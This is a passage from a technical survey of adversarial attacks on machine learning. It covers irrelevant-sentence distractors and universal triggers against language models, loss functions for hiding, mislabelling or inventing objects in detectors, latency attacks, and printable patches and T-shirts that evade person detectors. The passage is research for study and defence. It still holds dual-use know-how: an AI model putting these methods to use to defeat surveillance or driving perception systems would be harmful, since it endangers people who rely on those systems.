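Jia and Liang measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 for the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. AddSent lowered the average across 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4, and AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6, so the template alone caused about three quarters of the drop. People's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 under AddOneSent, so the correct answers were still clear to them.

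AddSent's adversarial examples exploit what Jia and Liang call overstability, which means the model doesn't react when a different name or adjective makes a sentence irrelevant to the question. Most adversarial examples exploit the opposite fault, sensitivity to changes that don't matter. In 96.6% of the errors that AddSent caused in the four main models, the wrong answer came from the added sentence.

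Jia and Liang then retrained one model on paragraphs with added distractors, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) tried to prevent this by varying both the distractor's position and the fake answers during training.

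### Answers that contradict each other

Some rules require a model's answers to be consistent with each other. For example, if one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) tests this rule on models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It also uses other rules, such as that every sentence follows from itself.

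This kind of test needs no labelled data. If a model answers "contradiction" for a pair of sentences in one order but not in the other, at least one answer is wrong, though we can't tell which from the rule alone. The reversed pair isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because reversing a pair can change the correct answer. For example, "A girl plays" follows from "A girl plays with a ball", but not the other way round.

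On SNLI's training pairs, three models broke the symmetry rule in 9.84%, 16.70% and 46.17% of the cases where they predicted a contradiction. In 24% of cases, the worst of the three also failed to predict that a sentence follows from itself.

Minervini and Riedel also searched for new sentences that would break the rules more severely. For symmetry, they maximised

$$\max\big(0,\; p(\text{contradiction}\mid s_1,s_2) - p(\text{contradiction}\mid s_2,s_1)\big).$$

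If the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 with the two sentences in one order and 0.10 when they are swapped, the loss is 0.85. The search changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and a language model screens out implausible results. The printed constraint mistakenly sets a maximum on the sentences' log-probability instead of a minimum.

Adding this loss to training made the models much more consistent. One model's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 83.3% on the test pairs where it had been most inconsistent, with each pair shown in both orders. Its accuracy on the standard SNLI test barely changed, from 86.3% to 86.4%, so that test had hardly revealed the problem.

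### CheckList

CheckList, introduced by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, organises such checks into a test suite. The tester goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple new sentences with known answers, usually made from a template such as "I didn't love the {food, flight, service}".
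- **Invariance tests** make an edit that shouldn't change the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- **Directional tests** make an edit that should move the answer a known way. Adding "You are lame" to a customer's tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

Only the last two edit an existing text, and only invariance tests always keep the correct answer the same. The table gives failure rates in per cent for three commercial sentiment services in 2019 and two research models.

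| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negation at the end of the sentence | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

An example of the last test is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT failed 84.8% of these sentences but got 91.5% of benchmark film reviews containing negation right. The template isolates a weakness that doesn't show in the benchmark average. But even a failure rate of 100% on one template doesn't measure how often customers write such sentences.

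CheckList also helped people find faults they had missed. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind one of the services found many new bugs in a product it had already tested extensively. In a separate study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. They found an average of 2.2 significant bugs without help, 5.5 with the list of abilities, and 6.2 with both the list and templates, so most of the improvement came from the list.

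### Universal triggers

A universal trigger is a short sequence of words that an attacker adds to any input. It works like a rule once the attacker has it, but finding it takes optimisation, as with universal image perturbations. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger $t_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong answer $\tilde y$:

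$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\tilde y,\, f(t_{\text{adv}};t))\big]$$

The semicolon means the trigger and the text $t$ are joined. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and uses HotFlip's swap estimate, averaged over a batch of texts, to choose better words.

Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from the triggers they added to film reviews, since adding "amazing" to a negative review might change its meaning. Their search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy at 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

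On SNLI, putting the single word "nobody" before the second sentence reduced three models' accuracy to 0.5% or less on pairs where that sentence follows from the first, although the search had used only two of the models. "Nobody" is also the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Choosing words from these statistics alone, without gradients, worked almost as well, with "no" reducing one model's accuracy to 2.26%. A simple rule could therefore have replaced the search in this case. Some of the successes are doubtful, because a reader might take "nobody" before a sentence as a denial of it, which would make "contradiction" the correct label.

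A trigger for reading comprehension surrounded "new york" with words such as "where" and "area". It made one model answer "new york" to 46.7% of all "where" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the trigger gave a rate of 49.2%, so the surrounding words worked as a reusable template. The trigger transferred poorly to three other models, which each answered "new york" at most 9.4% of the time.

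Strange triggers are easy to spot, so *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) developed ones that read more naturally. To do the same, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, required common part-of-speech patterns and penalised high perplexity. Their triggers reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%, but one of them was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a review that opens this way is arguably negative. Even the handwritten "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy to 38%, so much of the effect may come from the words' ordinary meaning.

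### Tests on newer models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 rules to language models in about 550,000 tests. Like Minervini and Riedel's logical rules, these rules need no labels because they check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for a single rule. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate, at 14%.

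*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that a manual check of 937 of these failures confirmed only about 62% as real. If that sample is representative, the true average failure rate is closer to 11%. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task, so some rules are reliable, while others are of little use without a human check. The three models tested, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, are also well behind current ones.

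Researchers have further tested irrelevant sentences on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any maths problem. GPT-4o proposed the sentences, a cheaper model called DeepSeek V3 tried the altered problems, and a third model judged the results (The Decoder, *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*). The researchers then tested the most effective sentences on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1.

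*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that adding the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a math problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. That could mean a rise from 1% to just over 2% or from 20% to just over 40%, so the relative figure alone doesn't show how serious the weakness is.

Distractors that resemble the problem can reduce accuracy much more. *DAGGER* (2026) added them to maths problems in Bangla. One small model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, while models specialised for reasoning lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question, like Jia and Liang's "NBC" sentence. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites work by Mirzadeh and co-authors in which an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy on English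 maths problems by up to 65%.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passages differed for each problem and were typically 37 words long. They lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy overall but didn't detectably reduce the drop caused by the passages.

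| Type of model | Number | Accuracy without passage (%) | Accuracy with passage (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 |

Models that reason by default lost a net 17% of the answers they got right without the passage, compared with 31% for models with no reasoning mode. This suggests that reasoning ability gives some protection, although the group with no reasoning mode has only five models and the groups may differ in other ways. Akimitsu concludes that it gives none, because the differences between the groups' losses, measured in points, are too small to be statistically reliable.

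The test also had no human participants, so we can't tell how many economists the passages would have misled. Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate of the 38 models, was among the least affected. However, the experiment dates from August 2026 and doesn't cover models released since.

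## Objective functions for fooling object detectors

An attack on a classifier has only one decision to change, but an object detector makes a separate decision about each of hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, many of which cover the same object. To hide an object, an attack has to push the confidence of every box that covers it below the threshold, because one box above the threshold is enough for a detection.

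### Suppressing every box

Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes cover one pedestrian, with scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55, and the score threshold is 0.5. Non-maximum suppression normally keeps only the 0.90 box. If an attack lowers only that box's score to 0.30, non-maximum suppression keeps the 0.60 box instead, and the detector still reports the pedestrian.

Whether an attack avoids this problem depends on how its loss combines the scores. The attack could minimize the highest score, the mean score, or the total excess over the threshold, $\sum_i \max(0,\, s_i-0.5)$. The table shows all three quantities for some possible results.

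| Scores after the attack | Pedestrian detected? | Maximum | Mean | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 (no change) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.55 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | No | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The mean is a poor guide, since it is lowest in the third row, where the detector still finds the pedestrian. Averaging over every box in the image would be worse, because most boxes cover background and already score close to zero.

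The maximum score falls below 0.5 exactly when the pedestrian disappears, and the first printed patch for hiding people used a loss of this kind. But the gradient of the maximum comes only from the highest-scoring box, so a step that lowers that box's score may raise another's. The excess over the threshold also reaches zero only when the attack succeeds, and its gradient covers every box still above 0.5. However, a box at 0.49 contributes nothing to this gradient, and the next step could push it back over 0.5. The attack therefore has to recheck all the scores after each step or aim for scores safely below the threshold.

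### Four goals

Besides hiding an object, an attack can make the detector mislabel one, report one that isn't there or run more slowly. For each goal, the table gives a typical loss that the attack minimises. Box $i$ has objectness $C_i$, probability $p_{i,t}$ for the chosen wrong label $t$, overall score $s_i$, width $w_i$ and height $h_i$, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

| Goal | Loss | Boxes in the sum |
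|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | $-\sum_i \log(1-C_i)$ | All that cover the object |
| Mislabel an object | $-\sum_i \log p_{i,t}$, plus terms that hold the boxes in place | All that cover the object |
| Invent an object | $\sum_i \max(0,\,\tau-s_i)$ | One or more on the background |
| Slow the detector | $\sum_i \max(0,\,\tau-s_i) + \lambda\sum_i w_i h_i$ | As many as possible |

The hiding loss has the largest gradient for the most confident boxes. If the objectness $C_i$ is the sigmoid of a raw score, the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is $C_i$ itself. Treating the scores in the example as objectness, the loss acts on all three boxes at once, with derivatives of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55, while a background box with objectness 0.01 has a derivative of only 0.01.

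Average precision doesn't distinguish between these goals, so *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines separate success rates for the first three. For hiding, the rate is the share of originally detected objects that no detected box overlaps after the attack. Mislabelling succeeds when an object keeps an overlapping box and gets the chosen label. For inventing, the rate is the share of images with more detections than before. One extra box anywhere in an image is enough for success, but an attack that erases two objects and invents two others would count as a failure.

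### Dense adversary generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated each candidate box as a classification problem of its own. Their method, dense adversary generation (DAG), attacks Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them. It works as follows:

1. Collect the proposed boxes that overlap a real object, with an intersection over union above 0.1, and give its class a score above 0.1.
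2. Choose a random wrong label for each class in the image, so that all boxes on dogs, for example, get the same wrong label.
3. Find the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly, and compute the gradient of the loss below over those boxes only.
4. Scale the step so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and apply it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no box keeps its correct label, or for at most 150 rounds.

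The loss is

$$L = \sum_{n\in T_m}\big[f_{l_n}(x,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)\big],$$

where $T_m$ is the set of boxes still classified correctly in round $m$, and $f_{l_n}$ and $f_{l'_n}$ are the logits of box $t_n$ for its correct and wrong labels. Dropping the boxes that already have a wrong label saves computation and stops the attack from spending its effort on them.

The detector may propose new boxes on the altered image that the attack did not target. To address this, Xie and colleagues made the original set of proposals much denser. They raised the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression of Faster R-CNN's proposals from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Any new box then lies close to one where the attack already fools the detector, so the attack usually works on the new box too.

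DAG reduced the mean average precision (mAP) of one Faster R-CNN from 69.1% to 5.9%. When the rows and columns of the same perturbation were shuffled, mAP fell only to 68.7%, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size. The perturbations transferred well between detectors with the same architecture but poorly to others. One set reduced mAP from 61.1% to 22.2% on a detector with the same architecture, but only from 69.1% to 66.0% on one with a different backbone (the network that extracts features).

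### Reusing the training loss

DAG needs a detector that proposes regions. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, removed this requirement by reusing the loss that trained the detector. Training changes the parameters to make the detector's output match a list of correct objects. TOG keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to make the output match a false list. For YOLOv3, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass, the loss is

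$$\mathcal L = \sum_i \mathbb 1_i\,\ell(1,C_i) + \lambda_1\sum_i(1-\mathbb 1_i)\,\ell(0,C_i) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal L_{\text{class}}.$$

Here $\mathbb 1_i$ is 1 if box $i$ is responsible for an object on the list and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is cross-entropy. The last two terms measure errors in position and label.

TOG hides every object by using an empty list. Every $\mathbb 1_i$ is then 0, so the position and label terms disappear, leaving only $-\lambda_1\sum_i\log(1-C_i)$, the hiding loss above applied to the whole image. TOG mislabels objects by listing the detector's own boxes with wrong labels. It invents objects by listing the original detections unchanged and raising the loss instead of lowering it.

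Raising the whole loss is a crude way to make a detector invent objects, because the loss also rises when the detector misses real ones. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* uses essentially the same formula for an untargeted attack, which made Faster R-CNN detect nothing in a picture of two cats. Its attack for inventing objects instead raises only the objectness part of the loss for an empty list of objects, which directly rewards new boxes.

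The original TOG attacks ran PGD for 10 steps and changed each pixel value by at most about 8/255. The table shows mAP in per cent on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes. SSD is another single-pass detector, and the number after its name is its input size.

| Detector | No attack | Hide | Invent | Mislabel | Hide, one pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
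| YOLOv3 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| SSD300 | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 31.8 |
| SSD512 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 46.2 |

The mislabelling column gives results for attacks that target the label the detector considered least likely. A low mAP there shows that the detector no longer assigns the correct labels, but not that it assigns the target labels instead.

Chow and colleagues also compared TOG's untargeted attack with three older attacks on a Faster R-CNN whose mAP was 67.4% before any attack. The older attacks included RAP, which attacks the region proposals, and UEA, which trains a generator to disturb the detector's internal features.

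| Attack | mAP after attack (%) | Seconds per image | Largest pixel change (levels of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.6 | 1.7 | 8 |
| DAG | 3.6 | 8.0 | 6 |
| RAP | 4.8 | 4.0 | 21 |
| UEA | 18.1 | 0.2 | 87 |

DAG is the slowest but makes the smallest changes. UEA did poorly partly because its 300 × 300 images had to be enlarged to 600 × 600. When the detector took 300 × 300 images directly, UEA reduced mAP to 3.9%. UEA transferred best to other detectors, but its changes were more than ten times as large as TOG's, so this result is weak evidence about its loss.

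### How the detector's design changes the attack

An attack on a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN can target either stage. DAG corrupts the labels of the proposals but leaves the proposals themselves unchanged. RAP lowers the objectness of the proposals and pushes their coordinates towards large errors, so that the second stage has little useful to classify. Neither attack works directly on a one-stage detector such as YOLOv3 or SSD, which has a fixed set of candidate boxes instead of proposals. The attacker can target all of these boxes from the start and doesn't need DAG's denser set.

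RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, always outputs 300 predictions. Its training matches each object to a single prediction, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression. Usually only one prediction per object should score highly, so an attack has fewer scores to lower, but it still has to stop another prediction from detecting the object instead.

These differences limit how well attacks transfer between detectors. TOG images computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300's mAP only from 76.1% to 75.8%, although both detectors had the same type of backbone. Resizing also weakens the attacks. When Faster R-CNN took 500 × 500 images instead of the 600 × 600 ones used to compute the attack, mAP recovered to 15.1% under TOG and 46.6% under DAG. Resizing may blur away DAG's smaller changes more easily.

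### Adding delay

Attacks on speed try to send as many boxes as possible to non-maximum suppression. If $n$ boxes pass the threshold and none overlap, the algorithm compares the first with $n-1$ others, the next with $n-2$, and so on, making $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. Doubling the number of boxes therefore roughly quadruples the work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also gives a roughly quadratic rate. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes the growth as factorial, but that would require multiplying the comparison counts instead of adding them.

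Phantom Sponges computes one perturbation for every frame of a video, using a loss with three parts:

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,s_i\le\tau}(\tau-s_i) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\overline{w_i h_i} \;+\; \lambda_3\,\overline{(1-\text{IoU}_j)}$$

The first part raises the score of each of the $N$ candidate boxes only until it passes the threshold. The second part shrinks the boxes that have passed, so fewer overlap and non-maximum suppression deletes fewer per round. The third part keeps a box on each object $j$ that the detector originally found, which makes the attack harder to notice. The bars denote averages.

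The first and third parts of the objective conflict. With all the weight on the first, 19,200 boxes reached non-maximum suppression, enough for up to 184 million comparisons, but the detector kept only 18% of the original objects. Reducing $\lambda_1$ to 0.7 and giving the rest to $\lambda_3$ lowered the count to 13,800 boxes and raised the share of objects kept to 56%. The main result is a 45% increase in processing time with 77% of the objects kept. In a video test, the rate fell from about 40 frames per second to 16, so each frame took about 2.5 times as long. The two results therefore can't come from the same setting.

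*Overload* (2023) criticises Phantom Sponges and an earlier attack called Daedalus for the amount of computation they need to calculate gradients over pairs of overlapping boxes. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), Overload instead focuses on increasing the number of boxes, guided by their positions in the image. *Can't Slow me Down* also cites SlowTrack, an attack that raised the crash rate of driving systems to 95%.

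Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 and RT-DETR don't use non-maximum suppression, so extra boxes hardly affect their own speed. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked the next program in the chain, a tracker that matches each detection to objects from earlier frames. Their loss counts detections with a smooth approximation,

$$\sum_i \sigma\big(50\,(s_i-0.25)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and 0.25 is the threshold. The attack raises this sum and also rewards boxes that are far apart, since they start separate tracks. For RT-DETR, it pushes each of the 300 predictions towards a score safely above the threshold.

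With pixel changes limited to 8/255, adding a single pattern to all frames increased the combined time of the detector and ByteTrack, a common tracker, by 47% for YOLOv10, 18% for YOLO26 and 9% for RT-DETR. No frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255, a much more visible change, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines.

The results also depend on the hardware. *TrackFlood* cites a test framework, EVADE, in which several published attacks on non-maximum suppression lost most of their effect on other hardware or in other model formats. Capping the number of detections passed to the tracker is a simple defence, but it can do more harm than the attack. For RT-DETR, a cap of 10 cut the slowdown from 8% to 1% but discarded 58% of the detections on unaltered frames.

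### Black-box attacks on causal pixels

*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, which attacks object detectors without gradients. BlackCAtt first masks different parts of the image to find a minimal set of pixels that still produces the detection on its own. It then adds noise only within that set, trying the set's pixels outside the detected box, those inside it, and the whole set. One version centres smooth patches of noise on the most important pixels. Once an attack works, BlackCAtt searches for a weaker version that still works.

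In 62% of detections by YOLOv11, some of these pixels lay outside the box. Altering a few outside pixels removed the detection of a cake that filled most of its picture, though the detector's confidence in the cake was initially only 0.27. In single-step tests on YOLOv11, altering the pixels inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the outside pixels.

A stronger version of BlackCAtt also uses the detector's scores. The table compares it on YOLOv11 with SparseRS, a random search for a few pixels to change. Both could change 0.5% of the pixels.

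| Goal and images | BlackCAtt success (%) | BlackCAtt queries | SparseRS success (%) | SparseRS queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a detection, several in the image | 16.0 | 189 | 13.0 | 383 |
| Remove the only detection | 58.2 | 133 | 76.9 | 432 |
| Change the label of the only detection | 4.6 | 204 | 5.6 | 930 |
| Add a detection to an image with one | 65.3 | 56 | 88.2 | 104 |

BlackCAtt did better only in the first row, which comes from a small supplementary test. If that test counted each of its 200 images once, the gap is 32 successes against 26, which could easily be due to chance. The query counts also exclude the search for the causal pixels, which takes about 2,125 queries per image. Including that search brings BlackCAtt's total in the first row to about 2,300 queries, six times as many as SparseRS. An attacker can reuse the same pixels for other goals on that image, but BlackCAtt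 would still need more queries in total than SparseRS for the three goals in the main test.

BlackCAtt's clearer advantage is that its changes are less visible. When SparseRS removed the only detection, the average LPIPS distance from the original image was 0.241, compared with 0.069 for BlackCAtt.

Adding a detection was the easiest goal for both attacks, as expected, since any one of thousands of boxes can produce one. Removing a detection was much harder on RT-DETR, where both attacks succeeded on 17% to 18% of images.

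### Detectors with limited sensitivity

One defence is to limit how strongly a detector can react to any small change. A function $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every input and every change. With $K=1$, a change of length 0.1 can't move the output by more than 0.1. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have a constant of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1.

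Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD this way in 2026 by constraining SSD's feature layers and class scores. SLipSSD is a variant that allows a larger constant. The researchers left out transformers because nobody has a satisfactory way to limit the sensitivity of self-attention, and two-stage detectors because region proposals are harder to control. The table shows mAP in per cent on Pascal VOC under white-box attacks with a Euclidean budget of 3.

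| Detector | No attack | PGD on class loss | DAG | TOG, hide | TOG, invent | TOG, mislabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 25.7 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 52.0 |

On Pascal VOC, LipSSD resists every attack better than SSD, but its mAP on unaltered images is 22 points lower. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, it lost only 3 points on unaltered images, and under the hiding attack it kept an mAP of 64.9%, compared with 1.6% for SSD. However, the KITTI test was considerably milder, because the attack budget was again 3 but the images were much larger. If the budget is spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by about 1.5 levels out of 255 on Pascal VOC and only 0.4 on KITTI.

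Adversarial training gave the standard SSD similar protection. Combining the two methods helped mainly against attacks not used in training. With a budget of 5, the combination raised mAP under the mislabelling attack from 38.4% to 53.7%, but lowered it from 16.8% to 13.2% under one of the attacks used in training. All the attacks tested used gradients, so the results don't fully rule out gradient masking, although the constrained layers are designed to preserve gradients.

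LipSSD has no proof that its detections will survive a given change. Its box coordinates have no sensitivity limit, and a proof would also have to cover the threshold and non-maximum suppression. Lébé and colleagues describe an earlier method, median smoothing, that gives guarantees for both boxes and labels, but it runs the detector 2,000 times per image, which would take 50 seconds at 40 frames per second.

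## How printed patches are made to survive the camera

The attacks on detectors described so far edit the image file. Someone walking past a surveillance camera can't do that, but they can change what the camera records, for example by holding up a printed picture. Limiting each pixel to a small change makes little sense for this attacker, because a camera may not register a change of a few brightness levels and the attacker can't repaint the background.

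Patch attacks therefore use a different constraint. Inside one region, the attacker may change the pixels as much as they like. Outside it, they may change nothing. If a mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the allowed set is

$$C(x) = \{\, x' : x'_i = x_i \text{ wherever } M_i = 0,\; 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \,\}.$$

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write a similar condition as an $L_\infty$ limit on the masked change. The budget can be as large as 1, the full range of a pixel value, so the size of the region matters instead, because a patch that covered a whole person would hide them from people too.

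### One sticker for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a patch that makes an image classifier report a chosen label $y^*$ wherever the patch appears. Let $A(p,x,l,t)$ be the image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$, after a rotation and rescaling $t$. They looked for

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t}\big[\log P(y^* \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

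The average runs over many images, so the patch can't rely on a particular background, and the attacker has to compute it only once.

In one test, the classifier VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier has to give one label to a picture with several objects, so it learns to label the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object.

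A patch that has to work on an unseen classifier, at any location and for a chosen label, must be much larger than one made for a single image and a known model. When the team tried the sticker on a phone app, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. This may be partly because they hadn't restricted it to printable colours. Patches disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of their effectiveness.

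Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster without affecting the rest of the picture. A patch trained for a different goal can make the detector miss objects elsewhere in the image. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes one by Liu and colleagues that lowered the mean average precision of a YOLO detector from 65.7% to 0.02%.

### Expectation over transformation

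Brown and colleagues' objective is a version of expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising one image, the attacker optimises the average result over a distribution $T$ of views, distances and lightings:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

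The second term penalises visible change, measured after the transformation because the camera records the transformed image. Computing the average over every possible view is infeasible, so each optimisation step samples some transformations and uses their average gradient.

Suppose an attacker wants to hide a person from a detector with a threshold of 0.5 and has three patterns to choose from. The scores in this example are invented.

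| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the front | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Score from the side | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score from far away | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Views in which the person is hidden | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Optimizing for the front view alone selects A, which fails from every other view. The average correctly ranks B above A, but C has an even lower average and still fails from far away. As with candidate boxes, the excess over the threshold is a better guide than the mean, and by that measure B is the best.

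Athalye's team first tested the method on 1,000 flat images with random rotations, scales, shifts, brightness and noise. A standard classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of the transformed views. They then made colour patterns for 3D models, where the transformation includes drawing the object from a random angle. For a fixed angle and lighting, this drawing step is linear:

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

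Here $M$ is a matrix that gives how much each point of the pattern contributes to each screen pixel, not the mask above. If a screen pixel is 70% one point and 30% another, a gradient of 2 at that pixel passes back to those points as 1.4 and 0.6. This makes the rendering differentiable, so the attack can improve the pattern by gradient steps.

Across 200 combinations of object and target label, the 3D patterns succeeded in 83.4% of views on average. They also needed about 100 times as much change per pixel as the flat images. Athalye and colleagues found that, in general, a wider range of transformations requires a larger change.

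They printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. The method isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the chosen distribution. Brown and colleagues, for example, advise keeping their sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

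### Ink, smoothness and folds

Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the colours they do print are often slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues treated these errors as another random transformation, scaling each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifting it by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also varied the lighting at random, multiplying the brightness by 0.5 to 2.

The more common approach adds a penalty for colours that the printer can't produce, the non-printability score. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, define it as

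$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{i}\min_{c\in C}\,|p_i - c|,$$

where $p_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ and $C$ is a list of printable colours. A pixel that matches a listed colour adds nothing. Another version, used for road signs, multiplies a colour's distances to all the listed colours instead of taking the smallest. Both are zero for an exact match, but they can differ greatly otherwise. If a colour is 0.5 away from each of 30 printable ones, the first version gives 0.5 and the second about $10^{-9}$, so the second hardly discourages that colour at all.

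The other usual penalty is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \sqrt{h_i^2 + v_i^2}$$

Here $h_i$ and $v_i$ are the differences in value between pixel $i$ and its neighbours to the right and below. A simpler version adds up the absolute differences. By this measure, a 4 × 4 black and white checkerboard scores 24, while a grid of the same size with a black left half and a white right half scores 4. Smooth patterns are more likely to survive printing and a slightly blurred photograph.

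Clothes also wrinkle, which rotation and scaling can't imitate. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) models wrinkles with a thin plate spline. The researchers match anchor points $q_k$ on the shirt between two video frames and fit a smooth warp that moves each point to its new position. The horizontal shift at a point $q=(u,v)$ has the form

$$\Delta(q) = a_0 + a_1u + a_2v + \sum_k c_k\,\|q-q_k\|^2\log\|q-q_k\|,$$

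and the vertical shift has the same form. The first three terms stretch, tilt or move the whole pattern, and the sum bends it locally. Training with random warps of this kind gave a shirt that succeeded 57% of the time against the detector YOLOv2, compared with 18% for an earlier flat patch printed on a shirt. The new pattern's success rate in digital tests was 74%, so moving to real cloth still cost 17 points.

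### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on road signs is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They minimised

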